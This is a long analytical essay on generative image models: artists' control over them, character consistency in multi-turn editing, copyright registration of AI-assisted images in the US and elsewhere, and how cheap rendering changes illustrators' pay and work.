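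Some corrections introduced new stereotypes. When a games artist changed a female AI researcher to a Japanese one, the office changed from bright to dark, which the artist connected with the cliché of Japanese overwork. When a designer described a café owner tired from a long shift, the blonde versions often smiled and posed anyway, while the Gambian and Latin American ones looked serious and busy.

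Censorship had its clearest effect before participants generated an image. A Pakistani film-maker avoided the word "prophet" because they feared it would produce a caricature, and described a silhouette with a camel instead. One result showed a camel's head in the man's hands, which the film-maker thought could offend believers by recalling the battle of Karbala. Another participant had expected the program to block an image of two men kissing, but it did not.

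Because the artists chose subjects they expected to go wrong, the study can't show how often such problems arise in ordinary work. The study also ruled out edits, which made some faults harder to correct than they would be in practice. The instruction "no glasses" failed, but an artist could quickly remove the glasses with a mask. A mask helps less with a stereotype that affects the whole scene, such as the dark office.

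The artists who used Noise Pilot had far more control. Over two weeks, the nine of them made 9,341 changes that could affect an image, and Smith and colleagues sorted these by depth:

| Depth of control | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording prompts and adjusting settings | 3,183 | 34% |
| Connecting steps before and after generation | 3,794 | 41% |
| Altering the denoising loop | 2,364 | 25% |

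At the middle depth, one artist built a "Pixel Art Factory" that made eight small compositions from a prompt and redrew each in a consistent style. Another chained inpainting steps, adding ten layers to a picture with a new prompt for each. Seven of the nine also altered the denoising loop. One of them blended a photograph of a building into every step to put more of his own creativity into the process.

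These counts probably exaggerate how much the artists preferred the deeper levels, since building a new process takes many small changes and rewording a prompt takes one. One participant admitted having to force themselves to use the unusual features and wrote, "Prompting alone is still king!" Another tried and failed to put a different image in each of the red, green and blue channels, then started connecting things at random. That led to a series in which sailboats seem to move across the water. Two artists also said the tool's image size, only 256 pixels square, kept them from the styles they wanted. More control gave these artists new things to try but did not always bring them closer to a picture they already had in mind.

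### The same character in many pictures

A picture book needs the same child on every page. This was hard for image models because each picture started from new noise, and a prompt such as "a girl with red hair and a green coat" fits many different girls. Reusing the seed didn't solve the problem, since a new pose or setting requires a new prompt, which changes the face too. *ReMix* (2025) describes the difficulty as keeping the character's appearance while adapting posture, surroundings and emotion. These two aims conflict, and *ReDiStory* (2026) found that with an earlier method a character's appearance could gradually change as the scenes became more different.

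One solution is to keep editing the same picture. The user asks the model to turn the girl's head, then to put her in a kitchen, and each result becomes the starting point for the next edit. *ACEdit* (Dorfman, Goren and colleagues, 2026) explains how errors can build up in this process. Developers train editing models on clean pictures, but after the first edit a model works on its own output, which contains small errors. It preserves those errors and adds more. Over 15 rounds, including ten with only an instruction to keep the image unchanged, the open model FLUX.2 Klein lost the fine texture of an animal's fur and shifted the colours.

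Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing*, tested multi-turn image editing on 100 sessions of ten edits each. In each session, six edits changed a detail and four changed the whole picture, for example its style. A session counted as successful up to a given point only if GPT-4o judged that every edit so far had followed the instruction and kept the picture consistent with the previous one.

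| Model | After 3 edits | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 (OpenAI, 2025) | 82% | 48% | 1% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI, 2026) | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Nano Banana (Google, 2025) | 67% | 66% | 56% |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google, 2025) | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Three open models | 92–98% | 43–57% | 3–15% |

OpenAI's models went from almost always failing to almost always succeeding in one generation. The open models were far behind, although Zhao and colleagues raised their ten-edit success to between 38% and 52% by training the models on their own imperfect outputs. ByteDance claims that Seedream 5.5 remains stable over as many as 100 rounds, according to gen-ai.news' *More Realistic Images More Stable Editing Across 100 Rounds* (2026). If GPT-Image-2 kept failing at the rate in the table, it would get through 100 edits without a mistake about two times in three.

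Dorfman and colleagues' remedy also suggests a workaround for users. During training, a second copy of the model receives the clean original and all the instructions so far, and its output corrects the copy that edits step by step. Someone whose picture is deteriorating can similarly return to the original and ask for all the changes at once.

Ten good edits to one picture do not guarantee that the girl will look the same in ten different scenes, because each new scene may need her from another angle or with another expression. *AnchorEdit* (2026) describes a common failure in which a model follows the instruction but loses the subject's identity. *Improving Character Identity Consistency in Diffusion-Based Visual Story Generation* (November 2026) compared several methods, including the open system StoryDiffusion, and found that characters' appearance drifted visibly with all of them in harder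 stories. Character.AI reported in *Post-training image models for fandom* (2026) that no general-purpose model kept characters recognisable at the speed and cost it needed, so it retrained an open one.

Neither source tests the best commercial models, which accept reference images and probably do better. OpenAI designed Images 2.5 to follow reference photos more closely, which should help with recurring characters. *Consistent Character Images Step by Step* (Tucker, 2026), a guide by a designer of online courses, still includes editing and repeated attempts as part of making a set. Reference images and conversational editing have made a short series practical for someone willing to check each picture, but there isn't enough evidence that they can keep characters consistent through a long comic with many poses and angles.

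### Whether control brings back the need to draw

Artists who favour finer control say it restores their authorship. Counting the choices they make supports this claim, leaving aside copyright in edited images. Suppose a sketch fixes fifty points, each to the nearest thirty-second of the picture's width and height. Each point takes 10 bits, so the sketch supplies about 500 bits, compared with at most 312 for a twenty-word prompt. The figure of 500 is also an overestimate, because the points in a drawing depend on one another. But nearly all of the sketch's bits concern composition, the largest choice a short prompt leaves to the model.

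The objection to controlling a model with a sketch is that the result depends on how well the user draws. The model follows a misplaced elbow in the control image as closely as a correctly placed one. The user can weaken the control to let the model correct the elbow, but then the model determines the pose again. If users must be able to draw to take back these decisions, the tool has restored authorship mainly to people who can already draw and so needed it least.

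This is true of overpainting and largely true of sketching, but less so of the other methods. Someone who can't draw can photograph a friend holding a broom and extract the pose, or arrange toy blocks and make a depth map from them. A mask requires only a rough outline around the fault. Altering the denoising loop requires a skill closer to programming. All these methods require the ability to see what is wrong with a picture and know what would be better, which people usually learn by drawing but can also learn from photography or film.

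Newer products reduce the manual part further. Black Forest Labs advertises a canvas in *FLUX 3 Image* where users place each element and then edit the picture one box at a time without moving anything else. Ideogram promises that its version 4.6 leaves the rest of the image untouched through repeated edits. If these claims hold up, fixing a local fault takes little more than pointing to it and describing the change. Trained artists will still be faster at difficult corrections, and some clients pay illustrators to redraw generated images entirely.

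Artists may want to keep doing the parts they can do themselves. When Hučko suggested a feature that would fill in a drawn outline, such as a skeleton, an illustrator replied, "I like doing the skeleton myself." The illustrator was happy to use generated pictures as references, but selling one that was almost finished would have felt like cheating, because clients pay for the time an artist spends drawing.

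## When the person counts as the author in law

An illustrator who sells a picture usually sells rights in it as well as the time spent drawing. Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy, sell and adapt a work, and the author can transfer that right to a client. If a picture has no author in law, the client gets no such right, and anyone may reuse the picture.

### Ideas and expression

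Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea. The idea of the crime cover is a rowing boat with one oar on the mud, seen from above. Any other publisher may commission a picture of that, however clever the idea. Copyright can only stop them from copying the expression, which includes the shape of this particular boat, the curve of the channel and the way the light falls.

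It is a bad idea to argue in court that the human supplied only the vision and the machine did all the execution. A judge could conclude that the human had an idea, the machine expressed it, and nobody owns the picture. A designer who wants to own the picture has to show that some of the expression was hers.

The person doesn't have to make every mark herself. In 1884 a company that had copied a photograph of Oscar Wilde told the US Supreme Court that photographs had no author, because a machine made them. The Court disagreed, since the photographer had posed Wilde, arranged the costume and draperies and drawn out the expression he wanted. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) applies this case to image models, along with later cases about people who had others do the work. In one, a man told a printer in detail how to rescale and relabel a set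 of maps, and the court held that the man was the author because the printer had only done a sort of transcription. In another, a charity commissioned a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed suggestions, but an appeals court treated them as mere ideas. Fra Bernardo, who specified Ghirlandaio's subject and the price of the blue, would have been in the charity's position.

### What the Copyright Office accepts

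The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not make someone the author of an image, "given current generally available technology". Courts can overrule the Office, but its view matters because American owners must register a work before they can sue over it. As an illustration, its staff entered a prompt into Google's Gemini for a cat wearing glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with a long list of instructions about light, fog and focus. The image included the glasses and pipe but not the highly detailed wood. Gemini also determined the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the staff used the same prompt again, Gemini generated a very different cat.

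A person can, however, claim copyright in their own work that remains visible in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with roses growing out of it and used a model to turn the drawing into a realistic portrait of a cyborg. The Copyright Office registered the picture, but only for the human drawing that was still "clearly perceptible" in it, such as the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems. The registration did not cover the lifelike surfaces, the light or the shadows. Another applicant used a program to repaint a photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and the Office refused registration because the photograph no longer showed clearly enough. A high strength setting in image-to-image generation may therefore leave too little of a sketch to claim.

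People can also hold copyright in how they select and arrange generated material, and in any creative changes they make to it. When Kashtanova used Midjourney to illustrate a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, the registration covered the text and the arrangement of words and pictures but none of the individual images. The US Copyright Office will generally not register an arrangement of only two or three elements. It considers tools that regenerate a chosen region more likely than prompts to support a claim of authorship, because the user can control where each element goes, but it decides each case separately.

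By these rules, the designer would have a fairly strong claim to the picture of the harbourmaster. She could claim the composition she sketched, the eyes she repainted and the burn mark on the oar, but not the coat or the sky. Her claim to the cover is much weaker. The missing oar was the decision that mattered most, but it is an idea, and the law lets anybody copy an idea. The model painted the mud that replaced the second oar, and a picture with a title and an author's name may have too few elements to count as an arrangement.

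### Six hundred prompts and thirty-five edits

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image that he said his machine had made by itself. The courts refused, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). Because Thaler said he had no creative part in the image, his case didn't settle how large a part a person needs to have to count as its author.

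Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* reports that he used more than 600 prompts. Allen picked one image from a set, altered it in Photoshop, enlarged it with another program and applied to register copyright in the whole picture. The US Copyright Office refused in December 2022 and twice more in 2023, and Allen sued in September 2024.

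The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) shows that its dispute with Allen is about the image Midjourney generated, not his edits to it. The Office had told Allen that his changes in Photoshop added "new creative authorship", and it says he could probably have registered the picture if he had excluded the underlying Midjourney image from his claim. He declined because he wants to claim that image too, and he argues that Midjourney is a tool like a camera.

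Both sides have finished their written arguments. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling by the end of September, but the case was still pending on 28 May, when the law firm Faegre Drinker discussed it in *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and no decision seems to have followed. The U.S. Copyright Office argues that the judge should overturn its application of the law to Allen's picture only if it was arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. If the judge agrees, he could find the refusal reasonable without deciding that prompting can never amount to authorship.

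Kent Keirsey succeeded with a narrower claim for *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. He runs Invoke, a company that sells image-generation software. He started with a generated picture of a face in stained glass with a third eye, then used inpainting to replace parts of it, choosing among several results each time. He made about 35 such edits, according to PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025). Invoke claimed the selection, coordination and arrangement of the pieces of the image, but not the pieces themselves. The Office rejected the application in August 2024, but registered the image on 30 January 2025 after seeing a video of Keirsey at work. In a letter quoted in Mondaq's *A Landmark Ruling US Copyright Office Grants Protection to AI Assisted Artwork*, it found "a sufficient amount of human original authorship" in how he had combined the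 material.

*U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025) points out that the registration was also good advertising for Invoke. In *Cheese and AI* (2025), the copyright lawyer William Patry noted that Keirsey's changes took only ten minutes. Allen spent far longer on his prompts, but the Office does not credit effort. Keirsey won because he claimed only an arrangement, so someone who copies a single piece of stained glass from his picture probably does not infringe his copyright.

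### Whether repeated prompting is control

Allen's position is stronger than the refusals suggest. Jackson Pollock didn't choose where every drop of paint fell. Painters in general don't know exactly how each dab will look, but they put it down, judge it and add another until the picture is right. The Evangelical Christian Publishers Association told the U.S. Copyright Office that someone who keeps revising a prompt until the image matches what they want is doing the same thing, and that unpredictable steps don't matter if the person controls where the process ends. In 1951 an appeals court remarked that if a clap of thunder makes an engraver's hand slip, the engraver may adopt the result and own it.

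The Copyright Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and where each addition went, and carried out these choices with his own body. In the Office's view, someone who revises a prompt is "re-rolling" the dice, which gives them more images to choose from but no more control over any of them. It also does not regard choosing one image as a creative act in itself. The law professor Daniel Gervais compared the prompter to a shopper who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery.

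Neither comparison is quite fair. Seeing the last throw of the dice doesn't help anyone with the next, but seeing the last image helps people revise a prompt, even if much of the improvement in Vafa and colleagues' experiment came from trying again. And unlike the shopper, who had no influence on the painting, the prompter caused the image to exist.

A demanding client is a better comparison. Suppose Allen had hired a painter and rejected 600 canvases, criticising each one. He would have greatly influenced the final painting, but the painter would still have been its author. I think this is the strongest argument against Allen's claim to authorship. An awkward consequence is that nobody owns the copyright if the prompter isn't the author, because there is no painter to own it instead.

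The U.S. Copyright Office accepted that its conclusion might change if users gained more control, and they have gained some. In Zhao and colleagues' test, OpenAI's 2026 model almost always completed ten edits in a row. A user who makes ten such edits decides ten things one at a time, which is much closer to Keirsey's method than to throwing dice. *AI generated image received copyright registration based on selection, coordination, and arrangement* (2025), a piece about Keirsey's registration by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, called the line between prompting and prompting through inpainting artificial, and newer editing models make that line harder to defend. But the Office also expected that software that rewrites prompts would weaken the user's claim, and chat assistants now rewrite prompts routinely. Their users may have a better claim to the later changes than to the first picture.

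### Courts in other countries

Chinese courts have been more willing to treat prompting as authorship. In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court ruled in favor of a man after someone used his Stable Diffusion image without permission. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the court found that his choice of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments reflected his own intellectual work and personal expression. The Office would probably have dismissed the same prompts and adjustments as instructions and effort.

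The ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts, and some claimants have since lost. A court in Zhangjiagang, near Shanghai, refused protection to a designer who had used Midjourney to make pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs. She couldn't reproduce the images or show that her prompts had determined enough of their content. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court publicised its own decision against a man who had no original record of how he made an image and offered only a later reconstruction. These courts still accept that prompting can be authorship, but they want evidence of what the person decided, the kind that Keirsey's video provided in Washington.

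Japan's 2024 guidelines list the content of the prompts, the number of attempts, the selection among results and any later corrections as factors to weigh. South Korea's guidelines are closer to the American position, and under them copyright covers only what a person changes or creatively arranges. Britain has an unusual rule, older than image models, that can protect a computer-generated work with no human author for 50 years. The copyright belongs to whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for the work's creation, but according to the U.S. Copyright Office, no court had applied the rule to generative AI by the time of the Office's report. A publisher that sells the same book in several countries could therefore own the copyright in its cover in one country but not in another.

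### What exclusive rights are worth to a buyer

Some buyers lose a lot if others can copy their pictures. *Tung Tung Sahur*, a character that looks like a cartoon stick, became one of the best-known figures in a genre of internet jokes called Italian brainrot. In *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art*, Brumfiel (2026) reports that somebody made the character with seven prompts, and that a legal fight was under way in August over who owns it, if anyone does. A toy company would want to know that before paying for a licence.

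Whether it makes sense to pay a person for the sake of ownership depends on four numbers. Let $L$ be the buyer's loss if others copy the picture freely, $q$ the chance that they will, $d$ the share of the loss that the extra legal protection would prevent, and $h$ the extra cost of the human work. The buyer should pay if

$$q\,d\,L > h$$

Suppose a company would lose £500,000 if others copied its new mascot, the chance of copying is 10%, and human work would prevent half the loss. The protection is worth £25,000, enough to pay an illustrator for weeks of drawing. If copying the crime cover would cause a loss of £5,000 and the chance of it is 2%, protection that prevents half the loss is worth £50. These figures are invented, but real buyers differ in the same way.

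Even a buyer who needs exclusive rights may not need much labour. If ten minutes of inpainting and a video are enough for a registration, nobody will pay a large premium for registration alone. The owner of a mascot needs more, because rights in the arrangement of patches in one picture do little to stop a rival from drawing the same character in a new pose. If an illustrator first designs the character by hand, the company can own the design itself and use a model to produce the variations. The need for exclusivity then gives the company a reason to pay for drawing as well as for supervising the model.

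Other protections weaken that reason. Trade mark law can protect a logo whether or not a person drew it, and a rival often can't tell which parts of a picture came from a model. The reason would almost disappear if the law gave generated images full copyright. Some people who wrote to the U.S. Copyright Office wanted this because they expected it to encourage more new work. The Office was not persuaded, because it thought AI companies already had enough incentive to develop their systems and feared that large numbers of generated images would crowd out human work.

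Leaving those images unprotected also makes them more attractive to anyone who doesn't need exclusive use. A magazine that needs a picture of a tired commuter loses nothing if another magazine prints the same one next week. Magazines have bought non-exclusive stock photographs for decades, and copyright gives them no reason to pay a person to refine a generated image.

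## How cheap execution changes the price of creative skill

Clients who don't need exclusive rights buy pictures largely on price, and much of that price covers people's time. A client who commissions a picture pays for several tasks together, including reading the brief, finding an idea, drawing it and correcting it. Image models save more time on some of these tasks than on others. When drawing becomes cheap, pay for the other tasks can rise or fall.

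### One commission, before and after

Suppose a picture takes two hours of vision and eight of execution, and the illustrator charges $50 an hour for both, so the client pays $500. An image generator then cuts the execution to one hour. The picture now takes three hours and, if competition makes the illustrator pass on the whole saving, costs $150.

How much work is left depends on how many more pictures clients buy at the lower price. The price elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If it is the same at every price, the number of pictures sold, $Q$, follows the price, $P$, like this:

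$$\frac{Q_{\text{new}}}{Q_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{P_{\text{new}}}{P_{\text{old}}}\right)^{-\varepsilon}$$

Total hours, $H$, are the number of pictures multiplied by the hours in each one, $h$. With a fixed hourly rate, the price falls in proportion to $h$, so

$$\frac{H_{\text{new}}}{H_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{h_{\text{new}}}{h_{\text{old}}}\right)^{1-\varepsilon}$$

In the example, $h$ falls to 0.3 of its old value. When the elasticity is exactly 1, the exponent is 0 and total hours stay the same, however much time the generator saves. This is because clients spend the same total amount on pictures as before, and at $50 an hour the same money pays for the same number of hours. With a lower elasticity they spend less in total and hours fall, and with a higher one hours rise. For a market that used to buy 100 pictures a month, the figures are:

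| | Before | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures sold | 100 | 183 | 333 | 609 |
| Vision hours | 200 | 365 | 667 | 1,217 |
| Execution hours | 800 | 183 | 333 | 609 |
| Total hours | 1,000 | 548 | 1,000 | 1,826 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, total hours fall to 55% of the old level while vision hours rise 1.8-fold. With an elasticity of 1.5, total hours rise 1.8-fold and vision hours sixfold. Execution hours fall in all three cases, and would return to their old level of 800 only with an elasticity of about 1.7. Someone who only renders therefore loses work in each case, while an illustrator who is good at both can move from drawing to ideas.

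The price elasticity of demand for pictures depends on their use. A novel needs one front cover at any price, whereas an online shop that used to photograph only its best sellers might want ten pictures of every product if pictures became cheaper. Elasticity also changes over time. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, studied two centuries of American textile, steel and car production and found that jobs grew along with productivity at first, often for a century or more, and fell only once customers had enough. VoxEU's *Automation and jobs* gives the example of cloth. In the early 19th century the average adult had one set of clothing, so people bought a lot more when cloth became cheaper, but by the middle of the 20th century people already had full closets.

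The first big fall in the price of pictures may bring in many small businesses that have never commissioned one, much as cheaper cloth led people with one set of clothes to buy more. But cheaper pictures don't give people more time to look at them, so demand could stop growing sooner than it did for cloth.

### Whether vision becomes the valuable skill

The growth in vision hours seems to support a popular conclusion. A press release on PR Newswire predicts that, as AI automates technical skills, the most valuable creatives will have "a clear vision, taste, and strategic thinking." *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) reaches a more careful version using a formal model, which assumes that software for thinking substitutes for skill in execution. In the model, such software always complements "opportunity judgement", the ability to notice that something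 is worth starting or improving. Whether it complements other judgement depends on the tool.

Spending more hours on vision does not guarantee higher hourly pay. Vision earns more per hour only if people who have it are scarce, buyers recognise it, and models cannot supply it.

It is doubtful that vision will stay scarce, because people who couldn't draw can now enter the trade and sell ideas. Suppose one person in ten has ideas good enough to sell, one in twenty draws well enough to be a professional, and the two abilities are unrelated. Then only one in 200 could work alone as an illustrator, but one in ten can if drawing no longer matters. The number of potential sellers rises twentyfold, while demand for vision hours in the table rises sixfold at most, so the pay for an hour of vision should fall. These numbers are invented, and the abilities are probably related, since people often learn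 to see by drawing. If half of those who draw well also have good ideas, the number of sellers rises only fourfold, and whether pay falls depends on the elasticity. On the art-sharing site that Zhou, Lee and Gu studied, new ideas came from more people after image models arrived, which is some sign of wider entry.

Ideas are also hard to sell on their own. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. A publisher who hears "a boat with one oar" can thank the designer and type the words into a chat assistant, and copyright law doesn't prevent this. Cheap execution removes the protection designers had when drawing was expensive and the publisher had to hire somebody to draw the boat, usually the person who had thought of it.

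Experienced judgement may well stay scarce, partly because the trade is training fewer people in it. The *AI & Creativity Report 2026* from D&AD, a non-profit that runs design and advertising awards, draws on conversations with 197 creative leaders. In a passage quoted in Creative Boom's *D&AD has a stark message for creatives*, the report argues that juniors developed their instincts by producing layouts, first drafts and mock-ups: "The repetition was the curriculum." An agency that gives this work to a model saves money now and can hope to hire seniors trained elsewhere. If every agency does this, good art directors become rarer, and those with experience can charge more.

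Buyers don't always recognise better judgement. If one of two covers is a full standard deviation better than the other, a client with fair judgement (a correlation of 0.5, as before) will prefer it only about 66 times in 100. D&AD's chief executive, David Patton, says in Creative Bloq's *Replacing creative jobs with AI could have a hidden cost* (2026) that bad work used to look lazy or derivative but is now competent, polished and generic. This makes it harder for clients to tell which work is better.

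Specialist juries may be better at recognising human judgement. Of the entries to D&AD's 2026 awards that declared using AI, 56.2% used generative AI, compared with 44.7% of the winners that declared using AI. This could mean that juries recognised human judgement, or that generative AI is more common in categories with fewer prizes. But few clients look at a cover as carefully as a jury does. Clients who can't judge the work often rely on the designer's reputation, which raises pay for designers they have already heard of but does little for a newcomer with better judgement.

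Models can already supply some of the vision, as Willison's parrot poster showed. If a model's suggestions cut the time spent on vision in each commission from two hours to half an hour, the price of a commission falls to $75. With an elasticity of demand of 0.5, total hours spent on vision drop to 65% of their old level instead of rising, although with an elasticity of 1.5 they still increase 4.3-fold.

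A client who needs to stand out still has a reason to pay for human ideas. In a test quoted by Creative Boom, D&AD's researchers entered the word "ketchup" and the model returned Heinz almost every time, which doesn't help another ketchup company. A client also gains no advantage from a model's usual ideas, because competitors can get them too. But a model can get beyond its first answer, as Gemini did when it had many personalities to draw on.

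The advantage of human involvement may also be temporary. According to *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), teams of people and machines briefly beat machines alone at chess and Go, until the machines improved so much that human help no longer made a difference. Pictures have no final score, so people's preferences will matter for longer. Still, it seems unwise to build a career that depends on models being unable to generate original ideas.

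### Easy tasks and expert tasks

David Autor and Neil Thompson, two economists at MIT, offer a better way to predict whose pay will rise. In *Expertise* (2025), they compare two American jobs that computers changed a great deal. Both involved a lot of routine paperwork in 1980, but by 2018 they had gone in opposite directions:

| | Hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | People employed |
|---|---|---|
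| Accounting clerks | $13.07 to $18.17 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 to $12.43 | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |

Autor and Thompson explain this by the tasks that remained. In their model, every task has a level of difficulty $t$ and every worker a level of expertise $e$, and a worker can do any task up to that level. Each worker also has to do all the tasks in a job that machines don't. The hardest remaining task therefore decides who can enter:

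$$e \ge \max\{\,t : \text{task } t \text{ in the job still needs a person}\,\}$$

Software took over accounting clerks' easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and left them the problems that required training. The job became more specialised, and fewer people qualified for it. Computers took over inventory clerks' harder tasks, such as working out prices, and left them counting and stocking shelves. More people could do that job, and the extra competition pushed pay down.

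To test the idea, Autor and Thompson examined 303 American occupations. They rated a task as more expert if its official description used more rare words that belong to one field. When the expertise required in an occupation rose by one standard deviation, pay rose by 18%, while employment tended to fall. Their model assumes that demand for an occupation's output has an elasticity above 1. They concede that the number of accounting clerks could instead have fallen because clients didn't need any more accounting.

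The same task can be expert work in one job and a chore in another. For many illustrators, rendering is the expert part, which clients can't do themselves. Once a model does it, the illustrator still has to understand the brief, write prompts, and choose and correct images, but many more people can do that to an acceptable standard. On this account, pay should fall and the number of illustrators should rise. An art director draws mainly to show clients what a picture might look like. If a model takes over that chore, the art director is left with the difficult work of choosing a direction, telling people what is wrong with a picture and persuading the client, so the expected result is higher pay and fewer art directors.

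Growth in the number of illustrators can leave each with less work. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the number of illustrators grows by half, each has about 37% of the old hours, perhaps at a lower rate too. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) add that most models of this kind compare the labour market before and after a change and ignore the transition. These models assume that people who lose work find something else, but people can spend months unemployed or find that their skills don't fit the available jobs.

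In the model, expertise also varies along a single scale, which fits clerical work better than art. Drawing and developing concepts are separate skills, and some people excel at only one, so an illustrator whose work dries up can't count on becoming an art director. Rendering also isn't the expert part of every illustrator's job. Someone who draws beetles for entomologists is paid partly for knowing how many segments an antenna has, and could gain from a tool that does the shading. Art directors will lose expert work too if systems like the one Han and colleagues built take over the criticism as well as the mock-ups.

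### Who keeps the saved hours

In the worked example, the client gets the whole $350 saving, but this depends on how the parties set the price. D&AD reports that 70% of agencies have not changed what they charge, although AI has made the work faster, and that the gain has gone to clients. These claims seem to conflict, because an agency that still charges $500 for a picture that now takes three hours instead of ten earns about $167 an hour and keeps the gain itself.

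Both statements can be true if the agencies kept their hourly rates. The 4As, the trade association of American advertising agencies, notes in *Marketing agencies, pricing and AI* that agencies have almost always billed by the hour. Three hours at an unchanged $50 an hour comes to $150. Clients can also gain under a fixed fee, by getting more versions or rounds of changes for the same $500. Whether "haven't changed what they charge" refers to hourly rates or fixed fees, we can infer little from it about who is better off.

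Other surveys suggest that some agencies do keep part of the gain. Productive, which sells management software to agencies, surveyed 174 of its customers in March 2026 for *Agencies in the AI Era 2.0*. Most said AI had helped their revenue or profits, and of those that reported several benefits, 52% were keeping or raising their prices with better margins. In the company's first survey, in 2025, nearly a third of agencies said a client had asked for an AI discount, but only 13% had lowered their prices. These figures probably overstate how well the trade as a whole is doing, because the respondents are mostly well-organised firms whose executives were describing their own success. Forrester's *The Cost Of AI Productivity Is Less Creativity* reports that most agencies also pay for AI tools without charging clients for them, so those that bill by the hour can be paying for software that reduces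 their billings.

Individuals seem to keep less. Envato, a company that sells design materials and AI tools, surveyed 1,033 creatives in 103 countries. May (2026), in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, a sponsored article about the results, reports that 58% used AI every day but only one in four had seen any financial benefit. Envato has an interest in showing that AI is widely used, but less in showing that it doesn't pay. (Envato belongs to Shutterstock, whose studio division sponsored D&AD's report.)

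More than half of the AI users had used it on important client work without telling the client. Secrecy can protect a fixed fee, because a client who thinks the picture took ten hours won't ask for a discount. But a rival with the same tool can still offer the picture for $200. In the long run, sellers keep the saving only if a long relationship, a recognisable style or a record of good work makes them hard to replace. An agency that runs a client's whole campaign is harder to replace than a freelancer bidding for one picture.

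D&AD says the most successful agencies now charge for the decision and the intellectual property instead of the delivery. This makes sense when the decision is worth a lot. If a better cover sells 400 more copies and the publisher makes $4 on each, the better cover is worth $1,600 more to the publisher, however long it took to make. But the publisher has to believe that this designer's cover will sell those extra copies and that a $150 cover won't. Designers also can't charge for intellectual property they don't own, and an American designer may hold very little copyright in a picture that a model generated.

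### Pictures people buy because a person made them

Some buyers value the time a person spent making a work. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues in *Someday we will all be artists* that people who enjoy art also want to know who made it and how. After discovering the band Geese, he read obsessively about its influences and samples, and the songs came to mean more to him. A perfect copy of the *Mona Lisa* doesn't lower the price of the original, and fans who could listen at home for almost nothing still pay a great deal to see Taylor Swift perform. Imas expects this demand to grow because, as machines make other goods cheaper, people will spend more of the money they have left on things whose value depends on the person behind them.

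This argument works well for paintings and concerts, but it applies to only a small part of commercial illustration. Most people who buy a crime novel never find out who designed the cover. A person's involvement matters more in a portrait, a picture book by a favourite illustrator, or a print from an artist the buyer has met. Sometimes a rule creates the demand for human work. Imas describes how the artist Chema Mendez assembled a collage about pain research from old paintings and scientific drawings in the public domain because the journal *Nature* has a strong policy against fully AI-generated images.

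Buyers also need to know that a person did the work. Suppose a client would pay $400 extra for a picture drawn by hand, which takes the illustrator seven more hours and costs $350 more to make. The sale makes sense if the client is sure the picture is hand-drawn. If the client suspects that only half of illustrators' promises to draw by hand are true, the extra is worth just $200, and an honest illustrator can't afford to do it. At least seven in eight promises have to be true for the trade to survive. Each honest illustrator who gives up makes the remaining promises less reliable, the same spiral the economist George Akerlof described for used cars in 1970. Clients have reason to be suspicious, since more than half of AI users in Envato's survey hide their use of it on some important jobs. Artists can prove their work by filming themselves, keeping their sketches or drawing in front of the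 buyer, but somebody has to pay for the time this takes.

Buyers can follow only so many artists, even if they trust them all. A reader who replied to Imas argued that when anyone can make accomplished pictures, more people will make art but fewer will gain lasting recognition. Taylor Swift can charge high prices because millions of people already know her story, and a thousand illustrators with equally sincere stories can't all have that audience.

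Imas finds reassurance in the history of photography, which took over the making of accurate likenesses and left painters to develop Impressionism and the movements that followed. He accepts that many portrait painters lost their livelihoods. Autor and Thompson observe that new kinds of expertise usually benefit different people from those whose skills have lost their value. Claude Monet, for example, was born in 1840, a year after the public first saw the daguerreotype, and his Impressionist work brought no income to portrait painters who had lost their customers in the 1850s.

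## What happened in markets for images

Many illustrators sell or show their work on websites that log every upload, order or sale. Economists have used these logs to compare markets before and after image models arrived, mostly with difference-in-differences. Most of the data on pictures end in 2023, when models still drew hands with six fingers and few users could correct a picture by asking for a change. The results therefore show how artists and buyers reacted to much weaker tools than today's.

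### Stock images

A stock image site sells ready-made pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists, who pay a subscription for a set number of images. In December 2022, one of the largest sites announced that artists could sell AI images if they labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. The site did not allow AI images of real brands, for copyright reasons. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used brand images as their comparison group. They collected nearly 3.3 million images under 1,841 narrow search terms and compared the 395 terms that were brand names, such as "Starbucks", with ordinary terms such as "tennis ball".

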